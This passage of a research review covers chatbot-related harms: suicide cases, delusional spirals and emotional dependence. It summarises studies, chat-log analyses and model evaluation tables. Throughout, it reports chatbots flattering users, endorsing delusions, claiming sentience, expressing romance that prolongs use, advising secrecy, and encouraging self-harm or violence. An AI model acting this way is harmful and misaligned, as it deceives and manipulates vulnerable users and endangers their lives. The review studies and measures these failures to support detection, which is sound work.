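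Some personas are written to encourage harm. Denecke and colleagues, whose work is in the same review, describe a character built to "coach" users into disordered eating. About 14,000 users had engaged with it. Because the creator intended this behaviour, an operator could catch such a chatbot by checking its persona before anyone starts a chat.

### Users who credit a companion with saving them

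Some users report the opposite effect. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them (3%) said the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. This is plausible because a companion is available at any hour, and some people find it easier to admit such thoughts to software than to a friend who might panic.

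The study cannot show that Replika saved 30 lives. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and the students might have credited Replika because they were using it when theirs did. The study had no comparison group of similar students who did not use Replika. The survey also could not reach anyone who had died, so it could have found people Replika helped to survive but would have missed any whose suicide it contributed to. News reports and wrongful-death suits have the opposite bias, because prevented suicides do not lead to news stories or lawsuits.

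Combining both kinds of evidence still does not give a rate of deaths caused or prevented. Calculating those rates would require knowing how many users died who would otherwise have lived, and how many lived who would otherwise have died, each divided by the total number of users. Nobody has observed either count. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week, but the estimate does not include what happened to them.

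Some users will die by suicide whether or not the chatbot has any effect. The American suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year, so among ten million users at average risk, about 1,400 would die by suicide each year. If the product raised or lowered that risk by 5%, there would be 70 more or 70 fewer deaths a year. The 36 press reports and the accounts of 30 grateful students are compatible with either effect. A product could also help many mildly distressed users while endangering a few who are acutely ill.

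### Signals in the conversation and outside it

The signals below come mainly from the lawsuits and case reports, which examine conversations that ended badly. Little is known about how often the same signals occur in conversations that end well, so their precision is largely unknown.

| Written by | Signal | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| User | States an intention to die, a plan or a date | A song lyric or a line in a role-play |
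| User | Says a final goodbye, or writes of joining the character after death | An ordinary sign-off or a romantic story |
| User | Mentions a recent attempt or injury | An account of recovery |
| User | Says that nobody knows, or asks for help hiding it | A wish for privacy, with help already in place |
| User | Calls a request fiction after the chatbot has refused it | Real work on a novel |
| User | Names a target and asks practical questions about an attack | Crime writing or interest in a news story |
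| Chatbot | Approves of the user's death or presents it as a reunion | A story that both sides had clearly set up as fiction |
| Chatbot | Gives practical information about a method | None that would make it safe after a disclosure |
| Chatbot | Advises secrecy or claims that only it understands | A dramatic line in a role-play |
| Chatbot | Carries on with the scene after a disclosure | A disclosure made by the user's character |

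An operator can act on the chatbot's messages with more confidence than on the user's. Deciding whether a user's goodbye is a suicide note requires guessing what the user means. But a chatbot reply that encourages suicide is unacceptable whether the user is in danger, joking or testing the product, so the operator can block it without knowing the user's intent.

A transcript also leaves out much of what a clinician would want to know. It may not reveal earlier attempts, access to means of harm, or whether a parent is in the next room. The user may be getting worse advice from another website, or good care from a therapist they have never mentioned. The transcript also can't show whether a user who stopped writing died, recovered or deleted the app.

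## Reinforced delusions

A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin et al., 2026) describes three themes that recur in reports of delusions involving chatbots. Users believe that they have awakened spiritually or uncovered a hidden truth about reality, that the chatbot is conscious or even divine, or that it returns their love. Most cases began with ordinary use and built up gradually. Nearly all the evidence concerns general assistants, especially ChatGPT, although many of the users came to treat the chatbot as a friend, partner or guide.

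### How the loop works

A user expresses an unusual belief, often as a question, and a sycophantic chatbot affirms it. The chatbot usually adds to the belief, for example by naming the user's theory or suggesting why experts have missed it. In the next message, the user takes these additions for granted and extends the belief.

The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its own praise also shapes what it writes next. A reply calling the theory nonsense would be inconsistent with the fifty enthusiastic replies before it. Stored memories can carry the theory into new conversations.

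Meanwhile, the user hears less from people who disagree. Unlike friends, the chatbot doesn't object or get tired of the subject. Some users show the chatbot other people's objections. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a log in which a user showed the chatbot articles and comments from acquaintances that contradicted the belief. The chatbot dismissed the articles and comments and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress, an idea that can lead a user to treat further criticism as proof.

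The chatbot can also introduce the false belief. Another user in the same study came to believe they had invented a way to see the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. The user then decided to notify space agencies.

People can get caught in this loop without reasoning badly. Suppose a user gives their theory a 5% chance of being right and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 19, so the user should be 63% confident after five agreements and 98% after ten. But the assumption is wrong if the chatbot agrees with everything. Its agreement is then equally likely whether the theory is true or false, so it isn't evidence, and the user should still be 5% confident. Moore and colleagues cite a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which sycophancy produced such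 spirals even in ideal Bayesian reasoners.

### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

News reports often call these cases "AI psychosis", but this is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis covers a wider set of symptoms, including hallucinations and disorganised speech, while most reported cases mainly involve delusions. The name also implies that the chatbot caused the illness, which nobody has established.

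Au Yeung and colleagues consider whether delusions reinforced by chatbots should become a separate diagnosis. A recognised category would prompt clinicians to ask about chatbot use, give researchers a common definition and help regulators count cases, much as they count the side effects of medicines. Gaming disorder set a precedent when it entered the International Classification of Diseases in 2018, which made clinicians more aware of problem gaming. However, clinicians can already diagnose a condition such as a manic episode and note chatbot use as a trigger. A category based on news stories and a few case reports may not describe a distinct illness, and the label could stigmatise patients or draw attention away from other harms. Most of the benefits seem achievable without a new diagnosis, since hospitals can ask every new patient about chatbot use and record the answers.

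### What the chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose relatives had reported it. They recruited participants through an advertised survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI, and left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. The study can therefore describe what delusional conversations look like, but not how often ordinary use turns into them. It also mainly concerns a general assistant rather than a companion product. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5, although the researchers could not identify the model for nine participants.

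The team read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each defining something a user or chatbot might do in a message. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, the user's relationship with the chatbot, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Google's Gemini 3 Flash applied the codes to every message, and its labels agreed moderately with the researchers' own. The shares below are averages across participants, so the two people who supplied 48% of the messages count no more than anyone else.

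| Written by | Behaviour | Average share of that side's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% |
| Chatbot | Attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% |
| Chatbot | Restates what the user said | 36.3% |
| Chatbot | Endorses a delusion | 29.4% |
| Chatbot | Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% |
| Chatbot | Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% |
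| User | Treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% |
| User | Expresses delusional thinking | 15.5% |
| User | Expresses romantic interest | 5.8% |

Moore and colleagues report in one place that more than 70% of chatbot messages contained some form of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% did. Both figures include messages that encourage the user or restate their point, as a good listener also does. Claims of grand significance are harder to excuse, such as one chatbot telling a user that their idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

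The share of messages that endorsed delusions was about twice as high for the chatbots as for the users. The chatbots may have been leading the users, or the difference may arise because chatbot replies are often longer, which gives the labelling model more text in which to find a match. The study also has no logs from unharmed users, who might get just as much encouragement from the same models.

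Romantic messages and claims of sentience tended to come before long stretches of further conversation. For each code, the researchers fitted

ln(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the behaviour is present, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (position in the conversation) + error.

More than twice as much conversation remained after a message expressing romantic interest, whether by the user or the chatbot, as after a message without it at the same relative position in the conversation (e^β₁ > 2). The ratio was above 1.5 for messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient. A declaration of love may keep people talking, but people who are already attached also talk for longer and are more likely to declare love.

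Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience, as it was on average across all the logs. That average includes conversations with no romance in them, so part of the difference is simply because romantic messages cluster together.

The chatbots' replies in a crisis were inconsistent. Moore and colleagues confirmed by hand that 69 user messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, but they encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. After 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. They encouraged or assisted it in 33.3% of cases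 according to the paper's chart, but 17% according to its text. Only three users sent five or more of the suicidal messages and only two sent five or more of the violent ones, so these percentages describe a handful of people.

### Replaying the conversations to newer models

Because GPT-4o is an old model, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models would reply in the same conversations. It used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each from 18 users' logs. At each user message, the model under test received the original conversation up to that point, including the original chatbot's replies but none of its own, and wrote a reply. GPT-5.1 then scored the reply from 0 to 10 for one of 16 behaviours.

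A reply counts as showing behaviour *a* if its score reaches a cutoff, which is 7 for endorsing a delusion. The model's result for that behaviour is

S_a = Σ_h Σ_u s_(a,h,u) / Σ_h U_h,

where *s* is 1 for a reply that reaches the cutoff and 0 for any other, *h* runs over the excerpts, *u* over the user messages in each excerpt, and U_h is the number of replies scored in excerpt *h*. If 60 of 500 replies reach the cutoff, the result is 12%.

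| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Assists or encourages violence | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 14.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 0.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 6.0% | 47.4% |
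| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, high reasoning | 19.8% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 2.5% | 17.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 14.9% | 37.4% |

The original replies are a poor baseline because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. A new set of replies would probably look better whichever model wrote them. When the researchers reran GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, it endorsed delusions less than half as often. The rerun also lacked the memory and hidden instructions that ChatGPT would have had, so the test may understate how often real products endorse delusions. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the GPT-4o rerun avoids the selection problem and still shows a large improvement.

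Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions in 18.5% of replies, half the rate of its successor, GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest almost three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed a delusion but also almost never discouraged self-harm, so a single safety score would hide its main weakness. Extra reasoning before the reply made little difference. The larger Qwen model's reasoning sometimes justified playing along by treating the exchange as fiction, although the user was serious.

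Longer conversations made several behaviours worse. The main test uses short excerpts, so the team reran GPT-5.4 with more of the original conversation included before each one. With 350 extra messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Earlier audits of crisis replies did not compare responses to the same message early and late in a conversation, and this test comes close to doing so. However, only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the two figures come from partly different sets of chats. In a regression that also accounted for how often the original chatbot had already shown the behaviour, each additional 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4, with no clear effect on sycophancy.

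*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) follows 15 models over 30 days of worsening delusions and identifies four patterns of response, which is another reason not to rely on short tests. The newest models in *DelusionEval* were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their makers have since released newer models, and the uneven record is a reason to test them rather than assume they are better.

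Many people use a weaker model than the company's best. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Network) found high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies from each of three versions of ChatGPT, though GPT-5 did better than the free product.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

To estimate how rare such conversations are, researchers need chats that were not selected for harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), a study co-authored by Anthropic staff, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study calls a conversation disempowering if it moves the user towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not really the user's own, or actions that conflict with the user's values. Claude models classified the conversations and summarised them in groups so that the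 researchers didn't have to read private chats.

In 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, there was severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This category includes fabricated information as well as delusions the chatbot confirmed, so it doesn't measure how common delusions are. In 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had acted on the belief by cancelling subscriptions, ending relationships or preparing public announcements, and most still held it when the conversation ended. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion.

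The conversations fit the proposed loop well. Claude more often validated what users already believed than made something up. Users typically asked for confirmation and built on it, and in most groups of conversations the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In one group, users presented glitches and coincidences as evidence of surveillance, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

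OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or around 560,000 of 800 million people. Anthropic's figure of 0.076% is similar only by coincidence, because it is a share of conversations rather than users. Many of those 560,000 people would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise was gradual and the researchers could not identify its cause. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects doesn't fully explain the trend. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or complaints about ordinary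 mistakes may have become a smaller part of the ratings as the model made fewer of them.

Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to conversations in general, including when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only where users had acted against their own values or judgement, and many of those users said they regretted it. A person who believes a delusion has no reason to mark the chatbot down for agreeing, so ratings are a poor way to detect this harm and risky to train on. In a test of one of Anthropic's reward models, selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering replies. This suggests that standard training may leave the problem in place even if it doesn't make it worse.

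### What clinicians have seen

Few of these cases seem to reach hospitals, or at least to be recorded there. Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 of them (0.013% of all the mental health patients, not just those with psychosis) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). According to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the team searched for keywords such as "ChatGPT". They would therefore have missed anyone whose doctor never asked about chatbots.

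The chatbot had made existing symptoms worse in 64% of the 28 cases but rarely set off new ones. In 21% of cases, it was itself the subject of the delusion. For 61% of the patients, this was their first episode of psychosis. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy. But ChatGPT also had far more users by then, and doctors had begun to hear about the problem.

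Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that the psychiatrist John Torous, after reading the news, expected a wave of patients with AI-related psychosis at his Boston hospital, but it never came. This counts against the idea that chatbots are causing a large surge in psychosis, but one hospital's experience cannot rule out a rare harm, particularly if some of the people affected never seek care.

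Case reports describe people with no history of psychosis. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) reports on a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and later asked it for advice about deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full-time. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot.

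### Cause, amplifier or coincidence

The best-supported finding is that chatbots can worsen delusions that have already begun. Doctors at Vanderbilt judged that this had happened to most of their 28 patients, and in the chat logs, chatbots repeatedly affirmed false beliefs. Many of the people in press reports also had earlier mental health problems. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) lists cases alongside each person's known vulnerabilities, including bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and alcoholism. One man with a history of mental instability developed delusions of persecution, which ChatGPT repeatedly validated. He later killed his mother and himself. In one of the few cases involving companion-style characters, a teenager with schizophrenia attempted suicide after a chatbot told her to during a crisis.

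Illness can also draw people to chatbots. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, and chatbots are available at any hour to discuss it. Mania often makes people sleep less and write more, so the eight weeks of intense use in Østergaard's case may partly have been an early symptom. Delusions also tend to involve the technology of their time. A psychiatric paper from 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. The Vanderbilt team found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no sign that they had used it.

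There is much less evidence that a chatbot can cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would develop one each year even if it had no effect, and some of them would be using it heavily at the time. One would therefore expect a few striking case reports whether or not chatbots occasionally cause delusions, though the cases in which the chatbot introduced the false idea make a causal role harder to dismiss. To distinguish coincidence from causation, researchers would need to follow people from before their first unusual belief, using both their chat logs and regular clinical assessments.

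As with replies that encourage suicide, an operator can block replies that affirm a delusion without waiting for that answer.

### Signals of a delusional spiral

The signals below come from the chat logs, the Claude study and the case reports.

| Written by | Signal | Level | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | States as fact that they have special powers, a divine mission or a world-changing discovery | Message | Fiction, a joke or sincere religious belief |
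| User | Treats ordinary events as proof of a plot, and adds more people to it over time | Conversation | Real stalking or harassment |
| User | Repeatedly asks for confirmation, as in "am I crazy?" | Conversation | Ordinary self-doubt |
| User | Pastes in a ritual text to "wake" the same chatbot in each new chat | User over time | A convenient way to restore a favourite character |
| User | Reports acting on the belief, such as warning the authorities or ending relationships | Message | A sensible decision with other reasons behind it |
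| User | Sleeps less, writes far more and mentions fewer people | User over time | A deadline or a new hobby |
| Chatbot | Confirms an implausible belief as true | Message | Both sides have clearly agreed on a story |
| Chatbot | Claims to be conscious, trapped or awakening | Message | A character in a role-play |
| Chatbot | Compares the user to a genius or predicts fame | Message | Clumsy encouragement |
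| Chatbot | Explains away evidence against the belief | Conversation | The evidence really is weak |
| Chatbot | Advises stopping medication or cutting off friends and family | Message | None for medication; a friend or relative may be abusive |

These signals will work less well on companion apps than on ChatGPT or Claude. A general assistant that declares its love or claims to be alive has departed from its normal role, but a companion app user may have paid for a character who does both. Checking whether a chat began as fiction doesn't help much either. One of the 19 users in the chat-log study started out writing stories with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a conscious version of one of the characters. A better sign on these products is that the user starts to treat the story differently, for example by making decisions about money, medication or other people because of something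 the character said.

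## Signs of emotional dependence in conversations

Someone who is close to a chatbot may talk to it every day, miss it when it is unavailable and turn to it when upset. Few people would see a problem with treating a friend this way. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) uses a definition from relationship research, in which two people are close if they influence each other strongly, often, in many kinds of activity and over a long time. Frequent contact is therefore part of closeness. It is also common among companion users. In one survey the paper cites, the 19 Replika users averaged two to three hours a day with the app.

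Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot. Frequent use means many hours or messages, whatever the reason. Emotional reliance means turning to the chatbot for comfort or help managing feelings. It becomes emotional overreliance when it is compulsive, shuts out other people or weakens the user's ability to make their own decisions. A widower who chats with Replika for an hour every evening may be attached and reliant without being overreliant. Someone who uses the chatbot for only ten minutes a day may be overreliant if they won't decide anything about their marriage without its approval.

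Nguyen and colleagues looked for behaviours that suggest compulsion, exclusivity or lost autonomy, rather than judging emotional dependence by intensity alone. When people use AI to make decisions, researchers can identify overreliance by whether someone accepts a wrong answer. Comfort can't be checked this way, so a limit based on intensity would require someone to decide how much comfort is too much.

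### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

The Taxonomy of Relational Risks has 14 codes for the ways users rely on a chatbot and 35 for harms that may accompany this reliance. Both lists were drawn from earlier research and then applied to real chats from two companion apps.

The chats came from an earlier survey of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, of whom 167 agreed to donate their data. Nguyen and colleagues left out 37 people who supplied only screenshots. They also removed 41 transcripts that were entirely roleplay, because what a user writes as a fictional character may not reflect how the user feels. That left 114 conversations from 110 people. Three to five annotators read each conversation, and a label counted only if most of them agreed on it.

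One message can receive several labels, so the counts below add up to more than the number of labelled messages.

| Code | What the user does | Labels | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share private life | Discloses feelings, health, money or family troubles for more than a practical purpose | 608 | 35 |
| Genuine companion | Treats the chatbot as a friend or partner, or as having feelings of its own | 457 | 58 |
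| Parasocial trust | Seeks or accepts its personal advice as credible | 201 | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for comfort, calm or closeness | 178 | 16 |
| Emotional deference | Lets it judge what their feelings mean or what to do in an important personal matter | 87 | 13 |
| Role adherence distress | Gets upset when it drops its expected role or personality | 42 | 8 |
| Emotional contagion | Shows a mood that the chatbot's words have visibly caused | 32 | 9 |
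| Attachment distress | Fears or grieves losing it, or a change in it | 27 | 2 |
| Identity integration | Describes it as part of who they are | 26 | 3 |
| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt, rejected or betrayed by it | 24 | 6 |
| Exclusivity claims | Says that it understands or supports them as no person can | 16 | 5 |
| Feel less alone | Says that it fills a gap in their human company | 7 | 4 |
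| No need to talk to others | Says that it reduces their wish for human company | 5 | 5 |
| Compulsive return | Reports trying and failing to cut down | 1 | 1 |

At least one of these behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations (63.2%), but in only 1,243 of the 12,726 user messages (9.8%).

Telling the chatbot that one's parents have been fighting is enough to count toward the 63.2%, so the figure is not the share of people who rely on a chatbot too much. The two most common codes, sharing private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, make up 62% of all labels, and neither behaviour is in itself compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. The codes that most directly express exclusivity or compulsion (exclusivity claims, no need to talk to others, and compulsive return) together account for 22 labels in at most 11 conversations. Nguyen and colleagues also caution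 that no single behaviour establishes dependence.

Five conversations contained 60.7% of the labelled messages (294, 240, 89, 81 and 51), while the typical conversation with any labelled message had four. The totals for individual codes can therefore depend on one or two people. For example, all 27 expressions of attachment distress came from two conversations.

### Which behaviours accompany harm

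Of the 35 harm codes, 20 cover harms to the individual, such as sadness, anger, loneliness or lost confidence. Ten concern a particular relationship, with another person or with the chatbot, and include dependency, lost trust and lower satisfaction. The other five concern the user's wider social life and include isolation and divorce.

Annotators counted a bad outcome only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot. One man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it replied by asking his name. His distress at that reply counts as harm from the chatbot, unlike his distress about the affair.

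Harm of this kind appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%), with 117 labels in all. The most common were negative emotions (37), dependency (19) and anger (14). Thirteen codes, including depression and isolation, never appeared. Only one label, for a divorce, concerned the user's wider social life.

Some of these harms are debatable. After her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, one woman wrote that she was beginning to hate herself and couldn't afford therapy. The suggestion reminded her of a real problem, but it was probably good advice. People may also have suffered harm that they never mentioned to the chatbot.

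By raw count, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion accompanied harm most often, with 27 co-occurrences. That behaviour is very common, however, so it had more chances to coincide with anything. Dividing by the number of labels gives a different order:

| Behaviour | Co-occurrences with harm | Per 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional deference | 20 | 23 |
| Emotional dependence | 25 | 14 |
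| Parasocial trust | 21 | 10 |
| Genuine companion | 27 | 6 |
| Share private life | 26 | 4 |

Letting the chatbot make decisions may therefore be a better warning sign than confiding in it. One man repeatedly asked a character called Psychologist how to handle a girl he liked, and eventually asked whether he should just carry on living as he was. But the figures come from only 12 people, and the two sets of codes overlap. One of the harms is "dependency", which unsurprisingly accounts for 11 of the 25 harms that accompanied emotional dependence.

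Twelve conversations showed visible harm, so at least 60 of the 72 with a reliance behaviour did not. A monitor that treated any of the 14 behaviours as a sign of harm would therefore have raised at least five false alarms for every correct one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend watching for behaviours that recur and combine, such as deference together with distress and fewer mentions of other support. This is sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether such combinations predict later harm.

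Leaving out roleplay made the labels easier to trust, but it may also have removed many of the people with the most trouble stopping. In Reddit discussions, Shen and colleagues (2026) identified 125 cases of "escapist roleplay", in which users become absorbed in a fictional world and often prefer it to their own lives. Their paper, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, also reports 86 cases centred on a companion and 13 of compulsive information-seeking. UBC's account of the study, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), attributes the pull partly to how easily a chatbot grants almost any request.

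### What teenagers describe

The donated chats came only from adults. The largest collection of teenagers' accounts is in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). The researchers filtered 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities by keyword. A language model then selected posts whose writers seemed to be aged 13 to 17, based on stated ages and mentions of school or parents. The team extracted 17,053 exact quotations from 3,930 of these posts. A program grouped similar quotations, and the researchers sorted the results into 53 topics under seven themes.

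The largest theme, with 1,730 posts, covered problems linked to dependence, including guilt, stigma, trouble with schoolwork and loss of control. Another 1,553 posts described the chatbot as a source of support that was always available, and 844 described effects on relationships and wellbeing. A post could belong to several themes. The counts don't measure how common these problems are among teenagers, because the keyword search favoured posts that mentioned both attachment and distress, or both overuse and attempts to recover. Nobody verified the writers' ages.

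The accounts show what dependence can look like in daily life. One user gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people while using the system almost every day. Another had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it wasn't real.

Some of the signs would be hard for a parent or teacher to notice. One student did well in several difficult classes but took no pleasure in it, and was still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. Others said their personalities were becoming more like those of the characters they played. Some also described benefits, such as practising romantic conversations with a chatbot before telling a crush how they felt.

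*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, found similar accounts of compulsive use and distress in teenagers' posts about Character.AI. Both studies rely on Reddit users who chose to write about their experiences, so they don't fully confirm each other.

### Companion roles and signs of addiction

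Agarwal and colleagues examined whether signs of addiction vary with the role a companion plays. They used a language model to extract 8,207 user-chatbot interactions from their collection of Reddit posts and to label each chatbot with one role. Friends made up 36%, romantic partners 31% and coaches 13%. The other roles were guardian, therapist, artist, twin, soulmate, philosopher and caretaker.

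The model then looked for six signs adapted from a general theory of behavioural addiction:

- the chatbot dominates the user's thoughts and routines
- the user relies on it to change their mood
- attachment grows
- the user feels anxious without it
- it disrupts relationships, work or other goals
- attempts to quit fail

Mood change was the most common sign across the roles and appeared in 38% of interactions with romantic partners. Disruption to daily life was more common with coaches (25%), guardians (19%) and friends (17%). The result for coaches is surprising because users also credited them with practical help and personal growth. Perhaps people whose lives are already in disorder are more likely to look for a coach.

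The signs are loosely defined. One worked example assigns two signs of addiction to an interaction in which a user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work. The researchers also redefined "tolerance", which normally means needing more of something to get the same effect, as "attachment to chatbot", though people can be attached to something without needing more and more of it. When human annotators checked a sample of 40 interactions, the model's addiction labels were 80% accurate. The percentages therefore measure the share of described interactions that contain a possible sign of addiction, not the share of users who are addicted.

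### Following users for a year

Forum posts and donated chats reveal little about who will develop a problem. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed 114 adults for a year. In August 2024, participants rated four motives for using AI: escape, social contact, entertainment and practical help. In August 2025, they rated, from 1 to 5, ten statements about problematic use, such as losing sleep because of AI or hiding how much they used it. The study mostly covered general assistants, so the results may not apply to companion apps.

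Few participants reported problems. The average score was 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of 3. The study therefore describes mostly mild differences among people whose use was under control.

People with stronger motives in 2024 tended to score higher for problematic use in 2025. Each additional standard deviation of overall motivation was associated with a score 0.37 points higher, after adjustment for age, education and earlier mental health conditions. All four motives, including practical help, predicted problematic use, but the sample was too small to rank them.

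Suh and colleagues then compared two possible links between motives and problems: using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (emotional use), and how often people used it (frequency). The strength of each indirect link is *a* × *b*, where *a* connects the earlier motive to the use, and *b* connects that use to the problem score. The link through emotional use was 0.58 × 0.55, or about 0.32, which is 60% of the total association. The link through frequency was 0.33 × 0.29, or about 0.10, which is 18%.

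So why people use a chatbot seems more informative than how much they use it. However, participants reported their emotional use and their problems in the same survey, so the study can't show which came first. People who already struggle to control their use may be more likely to turn to AI for comfort. The measures also overlap, because one of the ten statements is about using AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, but the link remained without that statement.

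The participants had also taken part in a 2024 experiment in which some had social and emotional conversations with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while the others used AI as usual. A year later, the first group scored 1.68 and the second 1.52, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). This is weak evidence that emotional use by itself does not lead to lasting problems, although a study this small could have missed a modest effect.

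### The dispute over the word "addiction"

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". As Suh and colleagues summarise the objection, researchers shouldn't treat intensive use as an illness without clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and trouble functioning in daily life. An emotional reaction such as blushing does not meet that standard by itself.

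The word "addiction" may also influence how people describe themselves. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reports an experiment with 824 adults who used Instagram. When researchers encouraged them to see their use as addictive, most readily did, many of them without real symptoms. The study concerned social media, but it is a reason to give little weight to posts in which people simply call themselves addicted to a chatbot.

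Wrongly labelling a user as dependent can do harm if it leads an operator to interrupt a relationship that supports them. Nguyen and colleagues worry most about people with few other sources of support. They also ask who should decide whether someone's reliance has become a problem.

Some users meet the critics' conditions. They lose sleep and neglect schoolwork, and they can't stop even though they know this is hurting them. Shen and colleagues describe "relapse dreams", in which people trying to cut down dream about using a chatbot. The comparison with friendship also has limits. Smith and colleagues point out that chatbots make only superficial demands, so users miss the experience of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one. Friends also get tired and have other plans, which limits how long a late-night conversation can last.

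The critics' conditions are a good test and don't require a diagnosis. Recording that someone has missed work because of an app and tried three times to delete it is more useful than calling them "addicted", and it avoids treating everyone who loves a chatbot as ill.

### What messages can show, and what they can't

Many of these conditions concern life outside the chat. Nguyen and colleagues found only one report of compulsive return, and none of the detectors they tested could find it. Such reports may be rare partly because the donated chats covered so little time. Among the 63 donors whose data had usable timestamps, the median history spanned 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours, and few people will describe a failed attempt to quit in that time.

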